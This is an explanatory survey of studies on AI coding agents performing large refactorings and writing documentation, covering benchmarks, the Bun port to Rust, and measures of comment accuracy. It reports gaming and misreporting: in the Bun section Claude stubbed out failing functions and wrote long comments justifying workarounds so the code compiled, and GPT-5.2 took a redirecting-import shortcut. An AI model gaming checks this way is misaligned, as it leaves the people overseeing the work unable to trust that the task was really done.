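For 150 of the files, the researchers also asked the same models directly to remove the smells. The typical direct edit changed 65 lines and removed 21% of the smells, while the typical REFINE edit changed 14 lines and removed all the smells. REFINE also kept public signatures more often (92% against 75%). But PMD both guided REFINE's edits and scored them, so the comparison on smells is biased toward REFINE.

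In a follow-up, *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026), the same researchers looked at the code around each edited file. They found at least one broken caller for 7.3% of 1,455 refactorings, and signs of changed behaviour in 19.9%. Targeted tests gave conclusive results for only 65 refactorings, of which 60 passed. A stricter screen rated 93.8% of all the refactorings as high risk, including 50 of the 60 that passed, so its warnings don't help a reviewer decide which edits to check.

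### What agents refactor in real projects

*Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) used RefactoringMiner to study 14,998 commits (saved sets of changes, each with a short description) by coding agents in open-source Java projects. About 89% of the commits came from OpenAI's Codex, so the results mostly describe that agent.

Of the agents' 51,412 refactorings, 36.6% were in commits whose descriptions didn't mention refactoring, which suggests that agents often restructure code while doing something else. The true share may be higher, because the researchers counted words as general as "add" and "fix" as mentions of refactoring. But they couldn't see the developers' requests, so some of these changes may have been requested.

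An earlier version of the study concluded that agents made mostly low-level edits, meaning changes inside a method that other code can't see. The revised figures are close to those for human developers:

| Level | What changes | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Only signatures, such as a method's name | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| Medium | Signatures and the code inside | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Low | Only the code inside a method | 27.6% | 24.4% |

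"High-level" here includes changes as small as renaming a method. The agents' most common operation was renaming a variable (7.6%). Removing duplicated code was the purpose of only 1.1% of their refactoring commits, compared with 13.7% of human refactoring in an earlier survey.

The typical commit that mentioned refactoring left the number of code smells unchanged. Medium-level changes made classes shorter, by a median of about 15 lines, though some of that code may have moved to new classes. Horikawa and colleagues didn't test whether the refactorings preserved behaviour. They advise developers to tell agents not to refactor beyond the task, and to put any cleanup in a separate commit. A reviewer can then expect only the task's commit to change what the program does.

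## What goes wrong when a refactoring spans many files or is left open?

Extracting a method usually affects one or two files, but reorganizing a package or replacing a testing library can affect a hundred. One missed file may stop the program from building. If the request is vague, the agent also has to decide what to change. CodeTaste and SWE-Bench ProMax, two benchmarks released in 2026, are based on large refactorings from real projects.

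### How CodeTaste works

In *CODETASTE*, Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) collected 100 refactorings from 87 open-source projects in six programming languages. They searched for commits that changed at least 45 files and whose descriptions contained words such as "deduplicate". They then used a language model to help pick out the commits that looked most like pure refactoring. The refactorings changed an average of 91.5 files and about 2,600 lines each.

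Each task has a detailed request and an open one. The detailed request explains the change in about 1,900 characters. The open request averages 38 characters and names only an area to work on, such as "Improve internal organization and naming". The agent starts from the code as it was before the developers' commit and can't see the project's later history.

An agent could pass the tests by changing nothing, so the researchers also needed to check whether the refactoring had taken place. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write search patterns for each task:

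- An additive rule describes code that the refactoring should introduce. It has to match something in the developers' version and nothing in the old one.
- A reductive rule describes code that the refactoring should remove. It has to match something in the old version and nothing in the developers' version.

The patterns describe code structure, so a different variable name or layout usually doesn't matter. A patch meets an additive rule if the new pattern appears at least once, but meets a reductive rule only if the old pattern is gone from the whole project. The average task has 18 additive and 63 reductive rules.

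The score for a patch is:

*P* × (rules met / all rules)

*P* is 1 if the patch passes the project's tests and 0 if it doesn't. Some tests give different results from run to run, so the researchers ran them five times on the old code and five times on the developers' version. A patch passes if its results are no worse than the worst of those runs.

One of the tasks comes from gqlgen, a library for the Go language. Go has two names for a type that can hold any value, `interface{}` and the newer `any`. The developers switched to the newer name throughout the project, in edits like this one:

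```diff
-func Print(value interface{}) {
+func Print(value any) {
```

The task has 17 additive and 73 reductive rules. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the change in about 193 files but left the old name in a few places. It met all the additive rules and 67 of the reductive ones, which is 84 of 90, or 93.3%. The patch scores 93.3% if it passes the tests and 0 if it breaks them. The leftover uses of the old name break nothing because that name still works, so tests alone would not reveal them.

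The rules and tests that make up the score both have gaps. In a task from the database tool Bytebase, Sonnet met every rule despite changing only 43 files, while the developers changed 51. The tests also vary in strength. The average task has 1,638 tests, but the researchers accepted projects with as few as ten, and only 30% of a project's tests had to pass before and after the refactoring.

### Results with detailed instructions

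| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Rules met | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76% | 89.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 47% | 70.4% | 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 67.0% | 32.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 49% | 62.8% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 30% | 36.4% | 10.7% |

Most of the gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from broken tests. Among the patches that passed, GPT-5.2 met about 92% of the rules and Sonnet about 75%. If Sonnet's patches had passed as often as GPT-5.2's and still met 75% of the rules, its score would have been about 57%, closing roughly two-thirds of the gap.

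Thillen and colleagues read some of the patches and found that GPT-5.2 made many small, separate edits, while Sonnet often ran one search-and-replace command over a whole folder, which takes fewer steps but is riskier. In a task from Mockito, a Java testing library, the developers renamed the class `VerifyingMode` to `OngoingVerifyingMode`. An agent that replaced the text everywhere, then ran the same command again to catch a file it had missed, would end up with `OngoingOngoingVerifyingMode` in the files it had already changed. Sonnet's replacements in that project caused build errors, though it met 99% of the rules. GPT-5.2 met all of them and the project still built.

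Sonnet ran the tests more often than GPT-5.2 did, so test frequency doesn't explain the difference. GPT-5.2's method cost an average of $5.17 per task, compared with $3.46 for Sonnet, and reached the $11 spending limit on 14 tasks.

Neither model changed much more code than the job needed. About half the lines they changed matched one of the rules, as in the developers' own patches.

### Results with only a focus area

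Thillen and colleagues tested the open requests in three ways. The agent either started editing at once, wrote a plan and then carried it out in a fresh session, or wrote five plans, from which a judge chose one to carry out. The judge was another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had read the detailed description of what the developers did.

| Model | Editing at once | One plan first | Plan chosen by the judge |
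|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7.9% | 15.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 7.2% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 7.0% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

Broken tests don't explain these low scores. When GPT-5.2 edited immediately, 87% of its patches passed the tests, more than with detailed instructions, but they met only 10.6% of the rules. They averaged 632 changed lines, compared with 1,978 with detailed instructions.

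When GPT-5.2 planned first, its patches were more than twice as large but did not fail the tests more often. Planning lowered the other four models' pass rates by 8 to 23 percentage points. With 100 tasks, each of GPT-5.2's scores has a margin of error of 4 to 6 points, so the gain from a single plan is likely but not certain.

The judge had information that a real assistant wouldn't have, but a developer who already has a design in mind is in a similar position and can choose from five plans with little effort. However, GPT-5.2 scored 20.6% when the judge chose the plan and 69.6% when it was given the detailed description, so writing down the design helped far more than picking from the model's suggestions.

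### Is a different refactoring a wrong one?

A low score on the open requests means the agent chose a different refactoring than the developers did, which isn't always a mistake. The table shows four of the requests and what Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it edited at once.

| Request | What the developers did | What Sonnet did | Rules met |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Modernize type declarations across the codebase" | Replaced `interface{}` with `any` | The same, with a few places missed | 93.3% |
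| "Update test mocking dependencies" | Moved 178 test files from an outside library to Python's built-in one, imported through a shared file | Updated 144 of the test files, but imported the built-in library directly | 15.6% |
| "Improve internal organization and naming" | Split a package into five and renamed several classes | Corrected typos in class names and removed a prefix from others | 1.0% |
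| "Refactor routing system" | Standardized the names of page routes in the web interface | Reorganized the routing on the server | 0.0% |

Sonnet found the one obvious answer to the first request. The last request could mean either part of the program, so the 0% result is due more to the ambiguous request than to the model. A human colleague would probably have asked which part to change.

The testing library is a harder case. Sonnet missed 34 files, which is a real fault, but it also lost marks for importing the library in a different way, a penalty Thillen and colleagues call "a bit harsh". GPT-5.2's shortcut is more difficult to defend. It added a small file that redirected the old imports to the new library and left all 178 test files unchanged. The tests would run, but developers would still see the old library's name in every file.

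The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to try to find and remove rules that demanded an arbitrary choice, such as a particular class name. A human expert checked 30 of its decisions. Gemini had kept 19 of those 30 rules, and the expert considered five of the 19 too restrictive. If that sample is typical, about a quarter of the additive rules penalize acceptable alternatives.

It is also unclear what a good score would be. The developers' own patch scores 100% by design, and nobody has measured how often a second developer, given the same short request, would choose the same refactoring. Developers might rarely agree on how to carry out "Refactor routing system".

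CodeTaste's scoring also conflicts with the advice against over-editing. Every task comes from a commit that changed dozens of files, so a small edit can never score well. But if an agent responds to a six-word request by correcting a few typos, someone can review the patch in a minute, whereas reorganizing 90 files without asking is much riskier. The better response to a vague request is probably a short plan that the developer can reject before the agent changes anything.

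Still, some of the failures would be mistakes under any reading of the request. Besides shortcuts like GPT-5.2's, Thillen and colleagues found agents that fixed one misspelled class and ignored the rest of the area. Others ran project-wide replacements that left the code broken.

### SWE-Bench ProMax

In CodeTaste, a language model wrote the task descriptions and the rules. For *SWE-Bench ProMax*, human experts rewrote each description with a model's help and removed unfair tests. They started with 29,782 commits and kept 170 tasks, from 70 projects in seven languages. The developers' patches changed an average of 11.5 files, not counting tests, and about 262 lines. In the largest task, from NASA's F Prime flight software, the developers changed 244 files to move the whole codebase to a new shared header file.

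A patch succeeds if it passes every test. The task descriptions are long and precise, so this benchmark measures how well agents carry out a refactoring rather than choose one. The best of the six models, GPT-5.2, solved 41.2% of the 170 tasks. With so few tasks, its true rate could be about 34% to 49%, so its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 (38.8%) and two open models (36.5% each) is weak evidence that it is better.

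Many of the tasks are not pure refactoring. The researchers had a language model label them, and it found new features in 43.5% and bug fixes in 41.2%. One task adds hourly scheduling to a chart-drawing program that could only schedule work by the day. A model that fails such a task may have restructured the code correctly but got the new feature wrong.

### How much difference does the harness make?

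The researchers ran every model in both mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal harness, and OpenHands, which has more tools, including one for structured file edits. A step is one action by the agent, such as running a command.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.8% | 41.2% | 25 → 115 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6% | 38.8% | 100 → 118 |
| GLM-5 | 22.9% | 36.5% | 109 → 114 |
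| Qwen3.5 | 20.6% | 36.5% | 155 → 141 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.5% | 32.9% | 85 → 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.5% | 19.4% | 58 → 51 |

Switching from the minimal harness to OpenHands nearly doubled GPT-5.2's resolve rate, a larger effect than the difference between most of the models. GPT-5.2 stopped after about 25 steps in the minimal harness, which is very few for a change to a dozen files. In OpenHands it took more than four times as many, and its average cost per task rose from $0.19 to $3.60. Extra steps can't fully explain the improvement from switching harnesses, because GLM-5 gained almost 14 points with hardly any more steps and Qwen3.5 gained 16 with fewer steps.

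The effect was smaller in another benchmark, *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), which compared mini-SWE-agent with each company's own harness on 70 refactoring tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 38.6% with mini-SWE-agent to 48.6% in Claude Code, and GPT-5.4 rose from 38.5% to 44.3% in Codex. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 34% in Google's harness.

Ben Amor and colleagues varied one part of the harness at a time. They tested a small model, Qwen3.6 Flash, on 100 Python tasks that each require changes to between 2 and 31 files. The model had either ordinary search tools alone or those tools plus an index of embeddings. The researchers built one version of the index by splitting the code at function and class boundaries, and the other by cutting it into fixed-length pieces.

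| What the request states | Ordinary search | Index split by function | Index split by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to change, where and how | 73% | 86% | 57% |
| What to change and where | 64% | 74% | 44% |
| Only the type of refactoring | 48% | 56% | 31% |

The same model solved between 31% and 86% of the tasks, depending on the request and the index. A bad index was worse than none, perhaps because a piece of code that starts halfway through a function is hard to interpret. The good index helped with every request, but it didn't make up for missing details. The model solved 73% of the tasks with a full description and no index, but only 56% with the vaguest request and the good index.

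The index split by function also improved the results of three larger models by 6 to 12 points. It made each attempt more expensive, but fewer failed, so the cost per successful refactoring barely changed.

Ben Amor and colleagues also let Qwen3.6 Flash hand parts of a job to other agents. With full descriptions, this setup solved 66% of the tasks, compared with 86% for the single agent. It failed 20 tasks that the single agent solved, and solved none that the single agent failed. These figures come from one run of each setup, and the checks examine the structure of the finished code without running it, so they could miss changes in behaviour.

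### Stopping before every file is updated

SWE-Bench ProMax compares the number of files changed by agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5) with the number changed by developers. The distributions were nearly the same for changes of up to about five files, but the 90th percentile was about 20 files for the developers and about 10 for the agents.

A patch that changes fewer files may still be complete, since the agent may have found a simpler design. But the researchers also report that agents often edited the central files correctly and left some callers, configuration files or test data unchanged. Failed attempts took more steps than successful ones, partly because agents repeatedly made an edit, saw a test fail and undid the edit. So the agents weren't simply giving up too soon, and many spent their extra steps on the files they had already found.

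Raghavendra and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because software engineers wrote a checklist for each of their tasks. An agent has to pass the tests and meet every essential item on the checklist. In one task, the request is to move the code for deleting a customer's web domain into its own function. The checklist requires the old location to call the new function and the agent to delete four imports that the old file no longer needs. A language model decides whether the patch meets each item.

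If only the tests counted, every model would have solved 60% to 80% of the refactoring tasks. The checklists brought the scores far below that. According to Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* leaderboard page, a common mistake is to create a shared function without using it everywhere, or without deleting the code it was meant to replace. A simplified case might look like this:

```python
# tax.py (new)
def add_tax(price):
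    return price * 1.2

# checkout.py (updated)
total = add_tax(price)

# refunds.py (missed)
refund = price * 1.2
```

The program gives the right answers today, so the tests pass. If the tax rate changes and somebody updates only `add_tax`, refunds will be wrong. Before the refactoring, a developer would have expected to find the rate in several places, but now `add_tax` looks like the only place.

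The models that found and edited more of the affected files also solved more tasks. They tended to search and read more code before editing, which fits the earlier finding that missing code does more harm than irrelevant code.

### How would newer models do?

Newer models have since replaced all those tested on CodeTaste and SWE-Bench ProMax, and there don't seem to be published scores for the leading models of late 2026 on either benchmark. In November 2026, LogicStar's *CodeTaste* leaderboard still listed only the five models from the original study.

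The SWE Atlas leaderboard is somewhat more recent. Claude Fable 5 leads with 54.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 (48.6%), Claude Opus 4.8 (46.7%) and GPT-5.5 (44.8%). Each score has a margin of error of nearly 7 points, and the model that marked the checklists was, like the top three, made by Anthropic. On 30 of the tasks, Anthropic's Opus models improved from under 20% to 45% in eight months, so current models would probably do better on the other two benchmarks too, at least when the request is detailed. There is no recent evidence on whether they would do better on open requests.

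### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Claude Fable 5 failed almost half of the SWE Atlas tasks, but a pre-release version had already helped complete a far larger job. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used that version to translate Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that translating the 535,496 lines of code took 11 days.

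Programmers have to release memory themselves in Zig, and mistakes had caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Otherwise, the new version was supposed to behave exactly like the old one.

Sumner didn't leave the design to the model. He decided to translate everything at once, and to keep the new code as close to the old as possible, even where a Rust programmer would have written it differently. In that respect the job was more like a CodeTaste task with detailed instructions than one with an open request. The work went roughly like this:

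1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide. Agents also listed which part of the program should release each piece of memory.
2. The agents translated three files as a trial.
3. They translated all 1,448 files. At this point, nothing worked.
4. They fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
5. They got simple commands to run, then worked through the failing tests until every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

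At its peak, the Bun project ran about 64 copies of Claude at once. Ben Amor and colleagues found that delegation made results worse, but their model had to divide each job itself. Bun's agents followed a written guide, and a program had already divided the files or errors among them.

### What the tests and the supervision contributed

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. On one version of Linux, 60,624 tests made about 1.4 million checks. According to Sumner, nobody skipped or deleted any of the tests.

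A test suite of that size also makes agents less likely to stop too early. The compiler errors and failing tests formed a list of the remaining work, and the agents kept going until the list was empty. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. An agent in SWE-Bench ProMax has less information about what remains to be done, because it starts from the old repository, without the updated tests that decide its score.

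But agents can also shorten such a list by cheating. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some functions that had errors with empty ones and began writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. On another occasion, agents interfered with each other's work by running version-control commands in the same folder, so he banned those commands. He generally corrected the agents' instructions and let them redo the work instead of repairing the code by hand.

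For each change, one agent wrote the code, at least two others reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the diff, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. One of them noticed that code the compiler had accepted would release the same memory twice, which can crash the program. Sumner also read much of the code, comparing it with the Zig original, and checked that the tests were really running before he merged the result.

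The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own product. Sumner says that Claude Code has used the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) provides some outside support for this, having found a Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code that was newer than any public release. This is a single project, and nobody has repeated it with fewer tests or less supervision to see which mattered most.

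Even with 1.4 million checks, the tests missed some changes in behaviour. By July, Sumner's team had found and fixed 19 regressions, which are things that worked before the change and not after it. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different. This line is simplified from one of them:

```rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file) == index);
```

The line adds a file to a list and checks that it is in the right position. The equivalent line in Zig always adds the file, but the Rust compiler removes the whole line from the version that users receive, so the file never reaches the list. The feature that updates a web page while a developer edits it then stopped working in some projects, though it still worked in the debug version.

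Another regression came from unfinished work. An agent had written 64 as a temporary value for a setting that was 2,048 in the original and left a comment that a later stage should replace it, but none did. This lowered the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects.

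## Is the documentation these tools write accurate?

Bun's agents found many of their mistakes through failing tests, but a false comment doesn't make an ordinary test fail. Google's analysis of failed requests also excluded documentation as partly subjective, and EDIT-Bench has no documentation tasks. Developers routinely select a function and ask for a docstring, but the accuracy of what current models write in response therefore remains unmeasured. Most of the evidence comes from studies of other kinds of documentation or of older models.

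### Four kinds of request

| Request | What the model needs | What the code usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a function | The function and any functions it calls | Which inputs the developer means to support |
| Explain code with comments | The code and the reason for each unusual step | The reason |
| Update documentation after a change | The diff and every passage about the old behaviour | Whether users rely on the old behaviour |
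| Write a project guide | The project's main parts and working setup commands | Who will read the guide, and what they want to do |

The reason for a design is the hardest part to recover. Suppose a program contains this loop:

```python
for payment in payments:
    send(payment)
    time.sleep(2)
```

If a program waits two seconds between payments, a model could add the comment "Wait two seconds", which is true but useless. The developer may have added the wait because the bank blocks anyone who sends more than 30 payments a minute, but that reason isn't in the code. If the model guesses "Give the server time to process the payment", a colleague might later shorten the wait for a faster server, and the bank would block the program.

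*Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (Kang, Milliken and Yoo, 2024) gives a real example from a method that sets how a program compresses files. According to the model's comment, the method accepts any option in a list. The developer's comment allows only four of those options, a restriction that doesn't appear in the method or its class.

### An error the function never raises

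Other mistakes contradict code that the model can see. This is a simplified Python version of one that Kang and colleagues found in a Java comment:

```python
def gamma_p(a, x):
    """Return the regularized gamma function P(a, x).

    Raises ValueError if a is not positive.
    """
    if a <= 0:
        return float("nan")
    return add_series(a, x)
```

The docstring is fluent, and raising an error would be a sensible way to handle a bad value. But when `a` is 0, the function returns NaN, a special value that means "not a number". A developer who trusts the docstring might write:

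```python
try:
    p = gamma_p(a, x)
except ValueError:
    p = 0
```

The last line never runs for a bad value of `a`. Instead, `p` becomes NaN, and so does any total that includes it.

### How researchers measure quality

The easiest method is to count the words that a generated description shares with one written by a developer, such as "Returns NaN if a is not positive."

| Generated sentence | True? | Words shared |
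|---|---|---|
| "Raises ValueError if a is not positive." | No | 5 of 7 |
| "Gives NaN for zero or negative a." | Yes | 2 of 7 |

Standard measures such as BLEU, which counts runs of words shared with the human text, are more elaborate but have the same weakness. The human text may also be poor, as Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. For *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), Katzy, Huang and colleagues had native speakers label 12,500 generated comments in five languages. None of the common automatic measures clearly separated correct comments from incorrect ones. Measures based on embeddings often gave high scores even to random words.

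People can judge meaning, but they often disagree. Crupi and colleagues had three people rate each of 1,163 code summaries from 1 to 5. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the ratings and found that all three people gave the same content score to only 51% of the Java summaries and 32% of the Python ones. A rating can also hide a specific error. Someone might give the `gamma_p` docstring a 4 because most of it is right.

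Using a model as the judge is faster, and the review *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026) cites several studies in which model and human ratings agreed well, one with correlations of 0.59 to 0.84. He et al. set a stricter standard by testing whether the judge agrees with a panel of human raters as well as one of those raters agrees with the rest. GPT-4-turbo, the best judge in the original study, agreed with the panel less than a human rater did. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement.

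A language model used as a judge could rank summaries well and still miss a false sentence in one. When Crupi and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo a description and a function and asked whether the function was correct, it accepted half of the wrong functions. Checking a docstring requires much the same comparison between a description and code.

The most direct method is to check every statement against the code. This would catch the `ValueError`, but it can't confirm a reason that only the developer knows. It also misses omissions, since "Takes two numbers" would pass.

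To detect omissions, Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026), in *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, test whether a model can rebuild a function from its description and the rest of the file. Their tool, Documentary, works in a loop:

1. A model writes the function from the current docstring.
2. It compares the result with the original code and lists the differences.
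3. It adds the missing details to the docstring and tries again, up to five times by default.

The rebuilt code passed tests for 53.4% of the functions. But the method favours long descriptions and gives full marks to a docstring that accurately describes a bug.

### How often is generated documentation wrong?

Kang and colleagues checked model-written comments on 180 Java methods by hand. About a fifth of GPT-4's comments contained a false statement, compared with a third of GPT-3's and at least half of those by StarCoder, an open model. Each model received only the method itself, so it had to infer what other functions did. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and there don't seem to be comparable figures for the leading models of late 2026.

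Katzy and colleagues labelled comments written by five small, old models. Of the English comments, 64% were correct, 28% were partly correct and 8% were wrong. Only 28% of the Greek comments and 12% of the Chinese ones were correct. The standard was strict, as a comment counted as correct only if it included everything in the developer's original.

*Remember Your Trace* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2026) split project guides into claims and had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for support for each claim in the source code. Haiku found support for 84.5% of the claims in guides that Claude Code wrote for 20 Python projects, and for 81.5% of the claims in guides by DeepWiki, a commercial documentation service. At Claude Code's rate, a guide with 50 claims would contain about eight that Haiku couldn't confirm, though some of those might be true.

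Bae and colleagues also found that when existing tools documented connected parts of a project, 13% of the pairs of documents contradicted each other on average. They attribute this to tools documenting each part separately. Their own system checks each new document against earlier ones, which reduced the contradictions by about three-quarters.

*DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark by Liu, Silva and colleagues, tests the newest models on documentation for a product's users. In an audit of 1,267 patches by AI agents, 36.6% contained a technical inaccuracy, but only 6.1% contained something invented, such as a command that doesn't exist. The most common fault, found in 45.5% of patches, was leaving out something readers needed to complete their task.

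One inaccurate patch concerned Helm, a tool for installing software on groups of servers. The agent wrote that version 4 uses a new method of applying changes by default for both installations and upgrades. That is true for new installations, but software installed with version 3 keeps the old method unless the user switches. In about a third of all runs, the agent stopped looking before it found the decisive evidence and made a plausible assumption instead.

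Two of the DoGBench researchers work for a company that builds documentation agents. DoGBench's 36.6% also isn't comparable with the one-fifth figure that Kang and colleagues reported, because a patch to a user guide is usually longer than a comment on a method and has more room for mistakes.

### Finding comments that contradict the code

Developers' own documentation is often wrong too. In *DocPrism*, Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2025) examined 1,991 functions from 20 popular projects and confirmed that the developer-written description contradicted the code in 11% of them. The true share could be higher, because they checked only the functions their tool flagged.

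Simply asking a model to find inconsistencies doesn't work well. GPT-4.1 flagged 82% to 91% of the functions, depending on the programming language, and the open model Llama 3.1 flagged even more. Many of the warnings were about details that the description left out, which is normal because a description should be shorter than the code. DocPrism, the researchers' tool, has Llama answer separate questions about three kinds of problem:

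- The description promises something that the code doesn't do.
- The description and the code conflict.
- The code does something that the description doesn't mention.

Ordinary software then discards the third kind. This reduced the share of functions flagged to 17%, and 63% of those flags were correct. The `ValueError` in `gamma_p` belongs to the first kind.

An earlier detector, C4RLLaMA, had a precision of 0.83 on a standard set of test cases but only 0.08 on the real Java functions. The inconsistent cases in the standard set pair an old comment with newer code, but the developers had updated both together, so those pairs never existed in a real project. Success on them is therefore weak evidence that a detector will help developers.

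Kang and colleagues checked comments by running code instead. A model writes tests from the comment, and failing tests suggest that the comment is wrong. For `gamma_p`, a test would pass in 0 and expect a `ValueError`, but the code never raises one. The share of tests that passed was strongly related to the comments' accuracy, whereas nine existing detectors and similarity measures showed no significant relationship. Those nine comparisons used only 141 comments, so they could have missed a weak relationship.

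An assistant that has just edited a function has another advantage, because it has a record of exactly what changed. In *Larger Is Not Always Better* (2025), Nguyen used this kind of record, called a diff, to find comments that an edit had made out of date. The method scored 4% to 11% higher than larger models fine-tuned for the same job.

### Do agents update documentation when they change code?

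*Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) covers 29,669 pull requests by coding agents. In 63.2% of them, the agent changed code without changing any documentation file. The share was 77.5% for refactorings and 55.2% for new features.

Those figures don't show that the agents neglected documentation, because a refactoring may need no new documentation and the study ignored comments and docstrings, which are inside code files. It also had no figures for human developers. Another study, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), provides more direct evidence of neglect. Of 214 agent pull requests that changed between submission and merging, 29.0% needed revisions to fill gaps in the documentation.

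A comment can be out of date even after a tool updates it. In an example from *LLMCup* (2025), a function had been changed to return true or false, but two automatic updates to its comment still described a list of names.

DoGBench tested how well seven agents decide whether to update documentation when given a code change or a reported gap in the documentation. The overall score combines the quality of the agents' patches with the share of unneeded updates they avoided.

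| Model | Made an update when needed (82 tasks) | Left the text alone when not (35 tasks) | Overall score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 29% | 34.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 49% | 46.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 57% | 40.0 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 91% | 60% | 43.9 |
| GLM 5.2 | 84% | 83% | 44.2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 80% | 77% | 47.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 86% | 41.2 |

The agents that missed the fewest updates also made the most unnecessary ones. Some of those edits may have been justified, since a few tasks count as needing no update only because the developers hadn't made one within 90 days. Documentation was also the agents' assigned task. An agent asked to fix a bug has to check the documentation without being told to, so the high figures in the second column may not carry over to ordinary coding tasks.

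### What wrong documentation does to later edits

Models also read comments, so a false comment can affect the next edit. An experiment by Macke and Doyle, cited in *Reversa* (2026), found that incorrect documentation made models worse at understanding code, while missing documentation did not cause the same kind of harm.

Documenting code before fixing it can make a bug look intentional. The faulty version of `is_adult` turns eighteen-year-olds away, and an accurate docstring for it would be "Return True if age is over 18", which presents the error as the intended rule. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) tested comments generated from faulty code, and every bug-fixing model did the same or slightly worse with them.

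*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar failure in an access-control program. A rule denying access was supposed to override the others, but the code applied rules in the order it received them. Automatically generated documentation described the code's existing behaviour, and an agent that relied on it failed the task, as it did without documentation.

Outdated project rules can waste time without spoiling the result. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested three outdated lines from the rule files of real projects. In 732 runs, agents fixed bugs with each line left as it was, corrected or deleted. One line gave a test command for a folder that no longer existed, and the agents used that folder in 78 of 80 runs.

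The failure was easy to miss because the agents often shortened the test output with a second command, and the system reported that command's success even when no tests had run. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the fix ran no tests. Sonnet needed about two more actions per run than with the correct command, an increase of a third. The researchers detected no extra effort with the other two lines, and the agents fixed the bug in nearly every run.

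No agent in the experiment corrected the outdated line, so the next one would have the same problem. Their task was only to fix a bug, though. Agents do edit such files in real projects, and *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) counted 692 agent pull requests that changed `AGENTS.md`. It is better to correct an outdated test command than to delete it, because deleting it saved Sonnet no effort. Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests.

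## Do developers keep the edits, and do they save time?

The acceptance rate is the share of a tool's suggestions that developers accept. Editors can record it automatically, but it is a weak measure of success because developers often accept an edit before running it. The patch that makes the shop's tea free would count as accepted even if the developer deleted it an hour later. At Google, deleting was the most common next action after accepting an edit.

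The acceptance rate also depends on how the tool presents its suggestions. The EDIT-Bench extension, for example, had a rate of 85.4%, but it showed developers two answers to choose from. In METR's first productivity trial, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs.

### How much of the code survives?

Survival measures what happens to the code later. Baumann and colleagues measured it at the moment developers committed their work, in two ways:

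- Coding efficiency is the share of all the code an agent wrote that reached a commit.
- The code survival rate leaves out code that the agent itself replaced before the commit.

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, later replaces 10 of them, and the developer commits 60. The agent's coding efficiency is 60%, and its survival rate is 60 out of 90, or 67%.

In one sample of open-source developers, coding efficiency was 59.4% and the survival rate was 65.4%. Developers deleted 29.8% of the agents' code before committing. Efficiency was higher in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code (65.0%) than in sessions where the agent and the developer both contributed (55.9%). This may be because the agents did better work or because the developers checked it less.

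In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked 648,959 lines of merged code that agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects. A line survives until a later commit changes or deletes it. They compared the two groups with a hazard ratio, the rate at which agents' surviving lines get modified divided by the rate for human lines. A ratio below 1 means the agents' lines last longer.

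The ratio was 0.83 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93) when every pull request counted equally, but the difference was no longer significant when every line counted equally. The researchers use an invented project to show how much this choice can matter. One pull request adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and 99 others add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The share of code that changed is 91% when counted by line and 1% when counted by pull request.

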